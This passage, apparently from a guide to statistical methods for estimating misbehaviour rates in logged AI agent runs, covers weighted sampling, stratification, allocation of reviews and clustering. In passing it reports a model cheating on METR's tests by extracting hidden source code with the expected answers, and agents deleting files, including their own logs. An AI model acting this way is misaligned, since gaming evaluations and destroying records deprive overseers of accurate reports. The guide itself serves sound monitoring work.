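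A run's inclusion probability, π, follows from the formula for its key. The key is below τ when U is above exp(−wτ). Since U is uniform, this happens with probability 1 − exp(−wτ), so π ≈ 1 − exp(−wτ). With τ = 0.01, a run with weight 1 has π of about 1% and stands for about 100 runs. A run with weight 50 has π = 39% and stands for about 2.5 runs, and one with weight 500 has π = 99.3% and stands for about one.

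In this example, 50 times the weight gives only about 40 times the probability, so an analyst can't just divide each outcome by w. Efraimidis (2010), in *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams*, illustrates this with a sample of two from four items with weights 1, 1, 1 and 2. The method is equivalent to drawing one item at a time, so the heavy item enters on the first draw with probability 2/5 or on the second with probability 3/5 × 2/4, for a total of 0.7. Each light item has a probability of 0.433. If the probabilities were proportional to weight, they would be 0.8 and 0.4. Yu (2010), in *On the inclusion probabilities in some unequal probability sampling plans without replacement*, proves that in this kind of sampling the inclusion probabilities are always more even than the drawing probabilities, and become more even as the sample grows.

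When the sample is a tiny fraction of the population, π is close to m × w divided by the sum of all weights. Dobi and colleagues leave out m, so their formula gives the probability for a single draw. This doesn't affect their estimates of rates, because m cancels, but it would make an estimated total m times too large.

Efraimidis also describes an algorithm by Chao that does make the probabilities proportional to the weights, except for very heavy items, which it has to treat separately. With weights 1, 1, 1 and 4 and a sample of two, the heavy item would need a probability of 2 × 4/7, which is more than 1. Chao's algorithm always includes that item and picks the other at random from the remaining three. *Exact balanced random imputation for sample survey data* (2016) gives the same rule for surveys in general, which is to set any probability above 1 to 1 and recalculate the rest.

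The formula 1 − exp(−wτ) is only approximate because τ depends on which items get small keys. Ting (2017), in *Adaptive threshold sampling and unbiased estimation*, explains that calculating the exact probabilities is impractical because it requires summing over a huge number of possible samples. His analysis offers a simple alternative in which the software keeps one extra item, uses its key (the (m+1)th smallest) as the cutoff, and leaves that item out of the estimate. Dividing each outcome by 1 − exp(−wτ) then gives an exactly unbiased estimate of the total, and the variance formula for independent selection from the previous section applies unchanged.

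Using the m-th key instead, as Pinterest does, makes the cutoff slightly too small and the sampling weights slightly too large. If all items have equal weight, the estimated total is too high by a factor of m/(m−1) on average. The excess is 0.01% for a sample of 10,000, the smallest daily budget that Dobi and colleagues list, but 5% for a sample of 20, so the extra key is worth storing when the review budget is small.

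### Why each run needs its own stored probability

Suppose a logger keeps 1,000 runs a day. On a quiet day the agent completes 10,000 runs and 1% are bad, so the logger keeps 10% of the runs, including about 10 bad ones. On a busy day the agent completes 100,000 runs and 5% are bad, so the logger keeps 1% of the runs, including about 50 bad ones. Of the 2,000 kept runs, about 60 are bad, or 3%. But across both days the agent had 100 + 5,000 = 5,100 bad runs out of 110,000, or 4.6%.

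With the sampling rates stored, the analyst can count each logged run from the quiet day as 10 runs and each one from the busy day as 100, which gives an estimate of 10 × 10 + 50 × 100 = 5,100 bad runs. Without those rates, or the daily totals needed to calculate them, the analyst can't make this estimate. Even if the dates survive, the analyst knows only that 1% of runs were bad on one day and 5% on the other, and the combined percentage could be anywhere in between. The logger's current settings don't help, because they show today's sampling rate and not the rate on the day of the run.

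Stored probabilities also keep analysts from pooling counts that were sampled at different rates. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a review of AI benchmarks, checked for papers that its search had wrongly excluded. The author reviewed 200 of 980,323 records in one pile, 100 of 25,079 in another and 50 of 131,525 in a third. One of these 350 records, or 0.29%, should have been included. It came from the pile of 25,079, so it stands for about 251 of the 1.14 million records, or 0.02%. An estimate based on a single case is very imprecise, but the raw share is 13 times as high only because of the sample sizes chosen. The author presents the counts separately, keeps the selection probabilities in the audit records, and notes that a population estimate would need them.

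### OpenTelemetry's travelling threshold

OpenTelemetry can store the sampling probability in the log itself. A trace is its record of one request as it passes through a system, and a span is one operation within that trace. An agent's run can be one trace, with a span for every model call and tool call.

OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, a specification still in development, gives each trace a random value R of 56 bits, a whole number from 0 to 2^56 − 1. By default, R comes from the last seven bytes of the trace's identifier. The operator's chosen probability determines a rejection threshold T = (1 − probability) × 2^56. The software keeps a span if R is at least T, and writes T into every span it keeps. An analyst can later turn the threshold back into a probability:

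probability = (2^56 − T) / 2^56

To save space, the software writes T in hexadecimal (base 16) and drops the zeros at the end. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* gives the example "th:c". Restoring the zeros gives c0000000000000, which is 75% of 2^56, so the software rejected 75% of spans and kept 25%. The weight of each kept span, which OpenTelemetry calls the adjusted count, is therefore 4. "th:0" means that the software kept every span.

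A missing threshold can mean that the selection probability is unknown, so it shouldn't be read as a weight of 1. OpenTelemetry requires any component that selects spans with an unknown probability to erase the threshold, so that nobody mistakes an old value for a valid one. An analyst who finds runs without a threshold should count them and find out where they came from before including them in an estimate.

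### Selection in several stages

A log may pass through several selections between the agent and the reviewer, and its probability of surviving them all depends on whether they use the same random value. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a website whose front end keeps all traces, whose storage service keeps 1 in 10 and whose cache keeps 1 in 1,000. If all three services compare the same random value R with their thresholds, any R above the cache's threshold is also above the other two, so the smallest probability applies and 1 in 1,000 traces is complete. If each service drew its own random number, the probabilities would multiply, and only 1 in 10,000 would be complete.

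The same distinction matters when one collector passes logs to another. Suppose the first keeps 10% of runs and the second is set to 50%. In OpenTelemetry's equalizing mode, the second collector keeps every run it receives, because those runs have already passed a stricter threshold, and π stays at 10%. In proportional mode, it keeps half of the runs it receives, and π falls to 5%. To do this, the software multiplies the two probabilities and compares the same R with the new threshold. In either mode, a later stage can't raise the probability, because it can't bring back runs that an earlier stage dropped.

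The tool's older mode, which hashes identifiers with a seed, makes it easy to get this wrong. According to the source code on pkg.go.dev, if two layers of collectors have the same seed, everything that passes one layer may also pass the other, even if their sampling rates differ. In the example, π would then be 10%. An analyst who assumed independent stages would calculate 5%, give every run a weight of 20 instead of 10, and double every estimated total. Operators who want independent stages have to choose different seeds.

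Reviewers can also select groups first and then runs within them. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) gives the example of choosing schools and then children. A child's inclusion probability is the school's inclusion probability multiplied by the child's probability of being chosen once the school is in the sample. If reviewers choose 20 of 200 customers at random and read 50 randomly chosen runs from each, a run from a customer with 500 runs has an inclusion probability π of 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and a run from a customer with 5,000 has π = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1%. The reviewers need to save both probabilities for each run, because the standard error depends on how many customers they chose as well as how many runs.

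Probabilities can also change from one draw to the next. In *APS*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to simulate the opinions of up to 10 million people over several rounds. They query the model for only some of these people and estimate the answers of the rest. In each round they check a sample of these estimates and correct the overall result with the difference estimator from the previous section, using each person's probability of selection for that round's check. Reviewers who sample agent logs weekly should likewise save the probability that applied in the week of the draw.

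### Overlapping rules and complaints

A run may qualify for a sample under more than one rule. Suppose one rule keeps 10% of all runs, and another independently keeps 50% of runs in which the agent used the internet. A run with internet use stays out of the sample only if both rules miss it, so

π = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

and its weight is about 1.8. If the two rules shared one random value, the larger probability would apply, and π would be 0.5.

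Many loggers record only the rule that selected the run, which leads to the wrong weight. Suppose the software applies the 10% rule first, and the analyst gives a run a weight of 10 if that rule selected it and 2 if the 50% rule did. A run with internet use then gets a weight of 10 with probability 0.1 and a weight of 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so on average it counts as 1.9 runs instead of 1. To avoid this, the software has to calculate π from every rule that could have selected the run.

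One of these rules can use complaints. Reviewers take every run that a user complains about, like the flagged runs in the first section, and a random sample of the rest. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs, reading only the 795 with complaints, of which 300 were bad, gave a bad-run rate of 38% instead of 1%. Suppose the reviewers also grade a random sample of 1,000 of the other 99,205 runs and find seven bad ones, about the number expected. Each run in that sample represents 99.2 runs, so the estimate is 300 + 7 × 99.2 = 994 bad runs, or 1.0%, with a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points.

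This only works if the log of every run that drew a complaint still exists. A logger that keeps 1% of runs, selected as each run starts, will have dropped most of the runs that users later complain about. The service needs to keep all logs until a fixed deadline for complaints, then draw the random sample from the runs without complaints. Complaints that arrive after the deadline can still go to a reviewer, but they shouldn't change any run's π.

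Keeping every log may be affordable. *Sampling Strategies*, a guide from the monitoring software company Sentry, recommends keeping 100% of agent runs and 20% of other traffic, because the model calls in a run cost far more than storing its trace. Sentry also argues that a 10% rate means losing sight of 90% of agent failures. Engineers who need to fix individual failures therefore have a good reason to keep everything, but a random 10% can still be used to estimate a rate. If storage is cheap and grading is expensive, it is best to store every log and sample which ones to grade, because the reviewers then control the probabilities themselves.

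Sentry's sample code also shows why the version of the rules matters. It keeps every run that arrives through one of three listed web addresses. For other runs, it follows any decision an earlier service has made and otherwise keeps 20%. If engineers launch an agent at a fourth address and add that address to the list a week later, π for the agent's runs rises from 20% to 100% even though the agent hasn't changed.

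### Runs lost after selection

Some selected runs never reach the grader because of a crash, a customer's request to delete data or a privacy rule. A run's true inclusion probability is then its selection probability times the chance that its log reaches the grader once selected, and that chance is unknown.

If a log's chance of surviving is unrelated to the behaviour, the remaining runs still give a fair estimate of the rate. This condition is often doubtful. For example, an agent that deletes files it shouldn't touch may well delete its own log. Suppose reviewers select 1,000 runs at random, 50 logs are missing, and 19 of the other 950 runs show the behaviour. Ignoring the missing logs gives a rate of 2.0%, but the rate in the full sample could be anywhere from 1.9%, if none of the missing runs showed the behaviour, to 6.9%, if all of them did. Publishing this range is more honest than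 assuming that the missing runs resemble the others, and it requires only a count of the missing logs.

Replacing a lost run with the next readable one hides the loss, because the sample then represents only readable runs. *EAIR* (2026), which used an AI auditor to look for problems in the logs of multi-agent systems, drew 100 logs with a published seed, fixed the list before the audit began, and replaced none of them. The auditor reported a problem in 29 of the 100. This isn't an estimate for the whole collection, because the study took nine or ten logs from each of 11 strata, regardless of the stratum's size.

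Evaluation software can also lose runs through an ordinary setting. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, describes an option that leaves failed runs out of the log so that users can find and repeat them later. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, part of the manual for its evaluation software Inspect, describes a stricter default that stops the whole evaluation at the first error, though users can choose to allow a set number or share of errors. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, another option records the error and still scores the agent's work up to that point. But if users let the software retry failed attempts, it scores only the last one. An agent that wrecks its environment on the first attempt and behaves well on the second would then count as well behaved. The resulting rate describes the population of final attempts, not all attempts.

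Researchers sometimes discard attempts deliberately, which can change a result by a large factor. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding the attempts in which METR detected cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

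Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The remaining attempts are also unlikely to be representative, since the model may cheat more on tasks it can't solve honestly. Counting cheating as failure keeps all the attempts and measures how long a task the model can complete within the rules, but it doesn't show what the model would have achieved if cheating had been impossible. METR considers none of the three figures robust, but publishing all of them lets readers see how much the estimate depends on the way these attempts are treated.

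### What to record

Dobi and colleagues save the sampled items, their weights and the cutoff τ for each day, along with the versions of the prompt, policy and model used for labelling, so that anyone with access can audit a published number. The table adapts this practice to agent runs, using an unflagged run from the worked example in the previous section. A run's row should be kept even if its log is lost, as far as privacy rules allow.

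| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion probability, with each stage listed | 0.01, one stage | Gives the weight, here 100 |
| Stratum | Unflagged runs, September | Gives the standard error, together with the counts |
| Frame counts | 98,000 runs in the stratum, 980 selected | Allows the analyst to check or rebuild π |
| Random value or seed | Seed 4417, sorted run identifiers | Allows an auditor to repeat the draw and see whether stages shared a random value |
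| Rule version | Rules 14, in force from 1 September | Shows which rules could have selected the run |
| Model version | Version 2 | Defines the population |
| Environment | Terminal and internet access, standard safeguards | Defines the population |
| Grader version | Grading prompt 6 and the model that applied it | Separates changes in grading from changes in behaviour |
| Reason for any loss | None, or "deleted at customer's request" | Allows the analyst to calculate a range for the missing runs |

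## Stratifying by model version, task and environment

Once the log records each run's model version and environment, an evaluator can compare similar runs instead of totals that pool unlike ones. Suppose a service replaces an old model with a new one. Some runs are ordinary chat, and in others the agent has a shell, a program that executes typed commands. The table gives the number of runs and the share in which the agent broke a rule.

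| | Chat runs | Bad | Shell runs | Bad | All runs | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 9,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 1.9% |
| New model | 2,000 | 0.8% | 8,000 | 8% | 10,000 | 6.6% |

The new model has a lower rate in both environments, but its overall rate is more than three times as high, because 80% of its runs had a shell, compared with 10% of the old model's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) credits Karl Pearson and Udny Yule with noticing similar effects about half a century earlier. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) points out that the reversal is not a contradiction. An overall rate is an average of the group rates weighted by group size, and the two models' runs are split differently between the environments.

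### Which mix of runs answers which question

A fair comparison of the models uses the same mix of runs for both. On the new model's mix, the old model's rate would be 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%, against 6.6% for the new one. On the old model's mix, the new model's rate would be 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.5%, against 1.9% for the old one. The new model does better by 1.6 points on its own mix but only 0.4 on the old model's, because most of the improvement is in shell runs, which are more common in the new model's mix.

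An operator deciding whether to return to the old model should use the new mix, since that is the work the agent does now. A manager staffing the incident team needs the unadjusted figures, which are 656 bad runs instead of 190. A series of reports covering many versions should use the same reference mix throughout, so that the trend reflects changes in the agents' behaviour rather than in their work.

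The unadjusted increase also matters if the release itself changed the mix. If customers gave the agent a shell because the new model was more capable, the release caused both the additional shell runs and the additional bad runs. The change in mix raised the rate of bad runs by 6.3 points (from 1.9% to 8.2%), and the better model lowered it by 1.6 points (from 8.2% to 6.6%), for a net increase of 4.7 points.

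The choice of mix can also determine which model looks better. If the new model's chat rate were 2% instead of 0.8%, it would be worse than the old model on the old mix (2.6% against 1.9%) and better on the new mix (6.8% against 8.2%). *De-paradox Tree* (2026) calls this heterogeneous effects and distinguishes it from confounding, where the groups being compared have different mixes. When effects are heterogeneous, the evaluator should report each environment separately, because any single figure depends on the mix.

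LMArena is a service where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) divided these comparisons into groups and found the winning model in each. Five groups defined by language and mathematics had four different winners, while six groups defined by language and code all had the same one. Some changes of winner may be due to chance, since each group has fewer votes than the whole. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model to reduce one bias makes others worse. The pooled results showed no such harm, but splitting them by context showed that biases about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability worsened significantly in ambiguous contexts.

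Splitting by environment doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. The new model's shell runs may involve harder tasks than the old model's, and splitting further by task could reverse the result again. An evaluator can't use the data alone to decide when to stop splitting, and also needs to know how each model came to receive its runs.

### The stratified estimator

In the section on weighting, reviewers drew separate random samples of flagged and unflagged runs. The estimate from such a stratified sample is easy to write in terms of rates. If stratum h contains N_h of the N runs in the population, its share is W_h = N_h/N. With p_h as the proportion of bad runs among the n_h graded runs, the estimate for the whole population is

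p̂ = sum of W_h × p_h over the strata

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate with π = n_h/N_h in each stratum, so it is unbiased as long as every stratum gets at least one review. To compare models on another mix, the analyst replaces W_h with that mix's shares. The variance is the earlier formula for a total, divided by N²:

Var(p̂) = sum of W_h² × (1 − n_h/N_h) × S_h²/n_h

When the outcome is either good or bad, S_h² is very close to the stratum's true rate times one minus that rate. Estimating S_h² requires at least two reviews per stratum.

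Differences between strata don't add to the variance of a stratified estimate. A simple random sample can by chance contain too many shell runs, which pushes the estimate up. Stratified sampling fixes the number of shell runs, so the remaining sampling error comes only from which runs are drawn within each stratum. Stratification therefore helps most when runs within each stratum are alike and the strata differ from one another.

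### What should define a stratum

A stratum should hold runs of the same system doing similar work. For an agent, this means runs that share the same exact model version, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools, permissions, safeguards, type of task and time window. Any of these can change the rate of the behaviour being measured, as the differences between models in AISI's hacking tests suggest.

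The evaluator has to know every run's stratum before drawing the sample. When comparing models, the evaluator should also define strata by the tools the agent had, not the tools it chose to use. Suppose the old model opens the shell for almost every task and the new one opens it only for hard tasks. Comparing the runs in which each model used the shell would then compare the new model on hard tasks with the old model on almost all tasks.

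Samples should be stratified by time because rates can change while the model's name stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic during successive deployments of the GPT-5 series (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). For the typical category, the rate varied more within one deployment than between adjacent ones. For the categories that varied most, above the 75th percentile, the change of model mattered more.

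The comparison covers GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues excluded GPT-5.4, for which they had only two weeks of data, and any week with less than half the usual number of samples. They warn that system-prompt updates and other adjustments during a deployment confound the comparison, so it doesn't show that an unchanged system drifted.

Some of the weekly variation is probably sampling error too. The GPT-5.1 data consist of about 200,000 conversations over four weeks. If each contributes one graded response, a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear two or three times a week, and its weekly rate could easily double or halve by chance. A rate for a whole deployment has less of this noise, so a comparison is more likely to find more variation within deployments than between them.

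One week's sample is a poor basis for a claim about a model version. It is safer to sample every week of the deployment and start a new stratum whenever the system prompt or a safeguard changes. If two versions are in use at the same time, comparing them over the same weeks removes the effect of traffic changes that affect both.

### Grouping runs after the sample is drawn

After drawing a simple random sample, an evaluator can still use post-stratification, which means grouping the graded runs and weighting each group by its known share of the population. Suppose reviewers grade 1,000 random runs of the new model and get 220 chat runs, 2 of them bad, and 780 shell runs, 62 of them bad. The raw rate is 6.4%. Weighting the two group rates by their true shares, 20% for chat and 80% for shell, gives 6.5%, which corrects for the small shortage of shell runs in the sample.

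With a large sample and a few big groups, post-stratification is nearly as precise as setting the strata beforehand and sampling each in proportion to its size. However, it can't guarantee that a small group appears in the sample, and it can't put more reviews where they would be most useful. It also doesn't correct for biased selection within groups. If the sample comes from a complaint queue and users in both chat and shell environments complain mostly about bad runs, bad runs will still be overrepresented after the two environments are weighted correctly.

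The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the grades. Someone who tries 50 ways of splitting the same runs will probably find a striking difference between some pair of groups by chance alone.

### Dividing the reviews between strata

Suppose a service has 90,000 runs in a restricted environment, where 0.1% are bad, and 10,000 with broad permissions, where 5% are bad. The overall rate is 0.59%. Reviewers can grade 1,000 runs.

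Proportional allocation gives each stratum reviews in proportion to its size, so the high-risk stratum gets 100 of the 1,000 reviews. The standard error is 0.24 percentage points, almost the same as for a simple random sample, because the difference between the strata accounts for less than 4% of the total variance. Most of the uncertainty is about which high-risk runs are bad, and only those 100 reviews reduce it.

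Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, minimises the variance for a given number of reviews. One more review in stratum h reduces the variance by about W_h² × S_h²/n_h². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than another, moving a review there would improve the estimate, so at the optimum it is equal everywhere. This happens when

n_h is proportional to N_h × S_h

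Here S_h is about 0.032 in the restricted stratum and 0.218 in the other, so N_h × S_h is about 2,845 and 2,179. The reviewers should grade 566 restricted runs and 434 high-risk ones. The standard error falls to 0.16 points, which would take about 2,240 reviews under proportional allocation. (If reviews differ in cost, the evaluator divides N_h × S_h by the square root of the cost per review. A stratum whose logs take four times as long to grade gets half as many reviews relative to the others.)

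The calculated standard error can be too small in such a sample. Among 566 restricted runs, we expect 0.57 bad ones, and there is a 57% chance of finding none. The estimated variance for that stratum is then zero, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.10 percentage points instead of 0.16. The resulting interval leaves out any uncertainty about the restricted runs, which make up 90% of all runs.

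Neyman allocation also needs the values of S_h, which depend on the rates the reviewers are trying to estimate. Rough guesses are often good enough. If the reviewers guess 0.2% and 3% instead of 0.1% and 5%, they grade 702 and 298 runs, and the standard error is still about 0.16 points. But if they guess 0.001% for the restricted environment and 5% for the other stratum, they grade only 116 runs in the first and 884 in the second. The standard error is then 0.27 points, worse than with no strata at all.

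Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, estimated the accuracy of an image classifier on many datasets, using ten strata based on the predicted probability that it would classify each image correctly. Stratification reduced the mean squared error more than tenfold in the best cases and made no difference in others. Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling because the predictions gave misleading values of S_h, the standard deviation within each stratum. On one dataset, it assigned too few labels to images for which the classifier's confidence was high but its predictions were often wrong. Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation, and suggest Neyman allocation only when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies.

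*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) reports that stratification reduced the variance by 21% and 22% in two applications where people had to code the data by hand. Neyman allocation added little, even when it used the true variances.

That advice suits outcomes with similar variances across strata, such as benchmark accuracy. With accuracies of 50% and 80%, S_h is 0.5 and 0.4, so Neyman allocation is close to proportional. For rare misbehaviour, S_h is roughly the square root of the rate, so a stratum with 50 times the rate of another has about seven times its standard deviation. Neyman allocation can then reduce the number of reviews needed by more than half, as in the example above.

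One way to guess S_h is to have a smaller model answer every benchmark question ten times and use the consistency of its answers to predict S_h for the larger model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, and add 0.75 to each prediction so that no stratum gets too few labels. On a set of 3,000 exam questions, their method's mean squared error averaged 84% of simple random sampling's, compared with 91% for proportional allocation and 83% for Neyman allocation with the true variances. In one test, their method beat Neyman allocation with the true variances, which should be the best possible, so their simulation results are probably off by a few percentage points.

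Their safety margin would be far too large for rare misbehaviour. Adding 0.75 to the standard deviations of 0.032 and 0.218 makes the two strata look almost equally variable, so the reviewers in the example would grade 879 runs from the first and 121 from the second, with a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. A better safeguard is to assume a cautious minimum rate of misbehaviour, such as 0.1%, for every stratum.

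*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) proposes using an automatic grader's confidence scores to estimate the unknown variances. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead estimates them during sampling. In each round, it draws a plausible variance for every stratum based on the results so far, then takes the next observation from the stratum where it would reduce the overall variance most. Strata with few observations have uncertain variances, so the method still samples them sometimes. A simpler method for a review team is to grade a small pilot sample first and use the results to divide the remaining reviews among the strata.

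### Allocating reviews for a comparison

Reviewers who want to compare the two environments need a different allocation. Ignoring finite-population corrections, the variance of the difference between the two rates is S₁²/n₁ + S₂²/n₂. This doesn't depend on the sizes of the strata, so the best n_h is proportional to S_h alone. In the example, this means 127 restricted runs and 873 high-risk ones. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.8 points, compared with 1.0 under Neyman allocation and 2.2 under proportional allocation. However, the estimate of the overall rate becomes less precise, with a standard error of 0.26 points.

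The comparison at the start of this section would require even more reviews. On the new mix, the old model's rate was 8.2% and the new model's was 6.6%, a difference of 1.6 points. If reviewers estimated these rates from 1,000 graded runs, treating the runs as samples of how each model tends to behave, the standard error of the difference would also be about 1.6 points, even with the best split across the four groups.

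### Too many strata

Stratifying by every relevant characteristic soon produces more strata than the available reviews can cover. Three model versions, four system prompts, five sets of tools, two safeguard settings, six task types and four weeks make 2,880 combinations, so 1,000 reviews would leave most of them with no reviews at all.

Researchers disagree on how much this harms an overall estimate. Fogliato and colleagues expect more strata to improve precision under proportional allocation. Liu and colleagues, using their own allocation, found that five strata did better than two or eight. Their average error was 84% of that of simple random sampling with five strata, 89% with two and 86% with eight. The difference between five and eight is small enough to be simulation noise. But with only one or two reviews in each stratum, the evaluator can hardly estimate the variance, and rounding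 can move the allocation far from the intended one.

Estimates for individual strata are much less precise than the overall estimate, because each relies on only its own few reviews. If 2 of 50 runs in a stratum are bad, the estimate is 4%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 13%. An evaluator can merge similar strata or combine several weeks, but this hides differences between them. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the strata separate and use a statistical model that estimates each one partly from the others' data.

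### Shrinking estimates for small groups

Robert Fay and Roger Herriot developed the standard method in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places. Their model has two parts. First, a group's direct estimate z, based only on its own labels, equals its true rate plus a sampling error with variance d. Second, the true rate equals a prediction from the group's known characteristics plus a deviation with variance σ², which the analyst estimates from all the groups together. The smoothed estimate is then

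γ × z + (1 − γ) × prediction, where γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

When a group is large, d is small and γ is close to 1, so the estimate stays near z. As the group shrinks, d grows and the estimate moves towards the prediction. Suppose the predicted rate of rule-breaking in an environment is 2%, and true rates typically differ from their predictions by 1 percentage point (σ = 1). If reviewers find rule-breaking in 6% of 5,000 runs, γ is 0.90 and the smoothed estimate is 5.6%. If they find it in 6% of 100 runs, γ is 0.15 and the smoothed estimate is 2.6%.

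Kawano and colleagues propose prediction-powered smoothing, which improves both parts of this average. It replaces z with a version of the difference estimator from the section on weighting that uses machine predictions for every unit. It also uses each group's average machine prediction to predict the group's true mean. An extended version uses a hierarchy of categories, so that each group's estimate draws more on data from other groups in the same category.

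They tested these methods on two datasets for which they knew every outcome. The first was the accuracy of phi-4, a Microsoft language model, on 9,324 benchmark questions covering 34 task types. The second was the PRISM ratings from the first section, divided into the same 63 groups. This time they drew proper stratified random samples of 10% of each dataset, which gave about 27 labels per task type and 108 per PRISM group. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) over 100 samples.

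| Method | 34 task types (percentage points) | 63 PRISM groups (points on a 1–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's own labels | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Own labels, with twice as many | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Shrinkage towards a common average | 8.0 | – |
| Own labels corrected with predictions | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Smoothing with a taxonomy | 5.9 | 1.7 |

Shrinkage alone hardly helped. Most of the improvement came from information about the groups, so the quality of that information matters more than the shrinkage formula. The task-type results in the table are based on the share of about 2,200 earlier models that answered each question correctly. With answers from only one small earlier model, smoothing reduced the error to 7.1–7.5 points.

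For PRISM, the predictions came from a language model judge and from facts about each response, including whether the participant chose it to continue the conversation, which strongly predicts the rating. A service without a similar signal, such as whether the user kept the agent's work, may gain less. With the judge alone, smoothing had an error of 2.3 points, or 1.9 points with the taxonomy.

Adding the taxonomy therefore helped when combined with the judge alone but hurt once the other facts were included. An evaluator can't know this in advance, so Kawano and colleagues developed a way to use the sample to choose a method. They split the sample into five parts, fit each method to four of them and compare its estimates with the direct estimates from the fifth. They then correct for the sampling error in those direct estimates. On PRISM, the estimated error of the chosen method was on average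 1.07 times its true error. Without the correction, the estimated error was four times too large.

### How smoothing can hide an unusual group

Suppose the environment with 6 bad runs out of 100 really has a rate of 6%, perhaps because someone switched off a safeguard there. The smoothed estimate of 2.6% has a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 4.4%, which excludes the true rate. Under the model, true rates usually differ from the predicted rates by only 1 point, so a group 4 points above its prediction is nearly impossible, and smoothing removes most of the excess as chance variation.

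A routine check for outliers would probably miss this group as well. The direct estimate is 4 points above the prediction, but with only 100 runs, sampling error and ordinary differences between groups have a combined standard deviation of 2.6 points. The excess is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is not unusual among dozens of groups.

In both of Kawano and colleagues' studies, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 93% to 96% of the time, averaged over all groups. The intervals could still miss the same one or two unusual groups in almost every sample without lowering that average much. Their procedure for choosing a method also combines the errors of all groups. This is reasonable for a general performance report, but a safety team often cares most about the worst group.

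Smoothing is riskier for rare behaviour. Kawano and colleagues note that the model's assumptions are weakest in the smallest groups, whose estimates also borrow most from other groups. The model treats sampling errors as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when a group has no bad runs or only one. Kawano and colleagues suggest that smoothing could be especially useful for monitoring rare outcomes, but they tested it on accuracy and satisfaction ratings, neither of which measures a rare outcome.

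If the evaluator knows that a safeguard was off in some environments, the model should include that fact so that it predicts a higher rate for them. Reports should also give each group's direct estimate and number of graded runs next to the smoothed figure, so that readers can see where the model has changed an estimate substantially. In the example, 400 more reviews of the suspicious environment would resolve most of the uncertainty. If 6% of all 500 runs were bad, γ would rise to 0.47 and the smoothed estimate to 3.9%, and the direct estimate would exceed the prediction by nearly three standard deviations.

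## Runs that are not independent of one another

If reviewers draw 1,000 runs at random from September's log, the usual standard error for September's rate is right even when one customer's runs tend to go wrong together, because the draw ignored who the customers were. Dependence between runs matters when reviewers select runs in groups, such as 50 runs from each of 20 customers. It also matters when they want to know how the agent behaves in general, beyond the logged runs, because related runs provide much of the same evidence.

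A set of related runs is called a cluster, and agent data cluster at several levels. Each step in a run depends on the earlier ones, so an agent that has misread its instructions may break the same rule at every step. Repeated runs of the same task share its difficulty. Runs by the same user or in the same codebase are affected by the same habits, permissions and bugs. Agents that can exchange messages may copy each other.

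### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, also written ρ but unrelated to Meng's, is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs from the same cluster. When the clusters are tasks, it is

ρ = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

Suppose two agents both succeed in half of their runs. One always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, so ρ is 1 and repeating a task adds no information. The other has a 50% chance of solving each task, so ρ is 0 and repeating a task adds as much information as running a new one.

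With m runs in every cluster, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect, which here comes from clustering instead of unequal weights. For 100 tasks run 10 times each with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 runs give about as much precision as 182 independent runs. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if all 1,000 runs were independent.

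Even a small ρ can greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with 25 test prompts written from each template and ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. If clusters differ in size, m should be the size-weighted average (the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the cluster sizes), because most runs belong to the larger clusters. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) analyses 25,028 partial solutions to 500 reasoning questions, with a plain average of 50 per question and a weighted average of 61. It estimates the effective sample size at 812, or about 1,300 using a resampling method.

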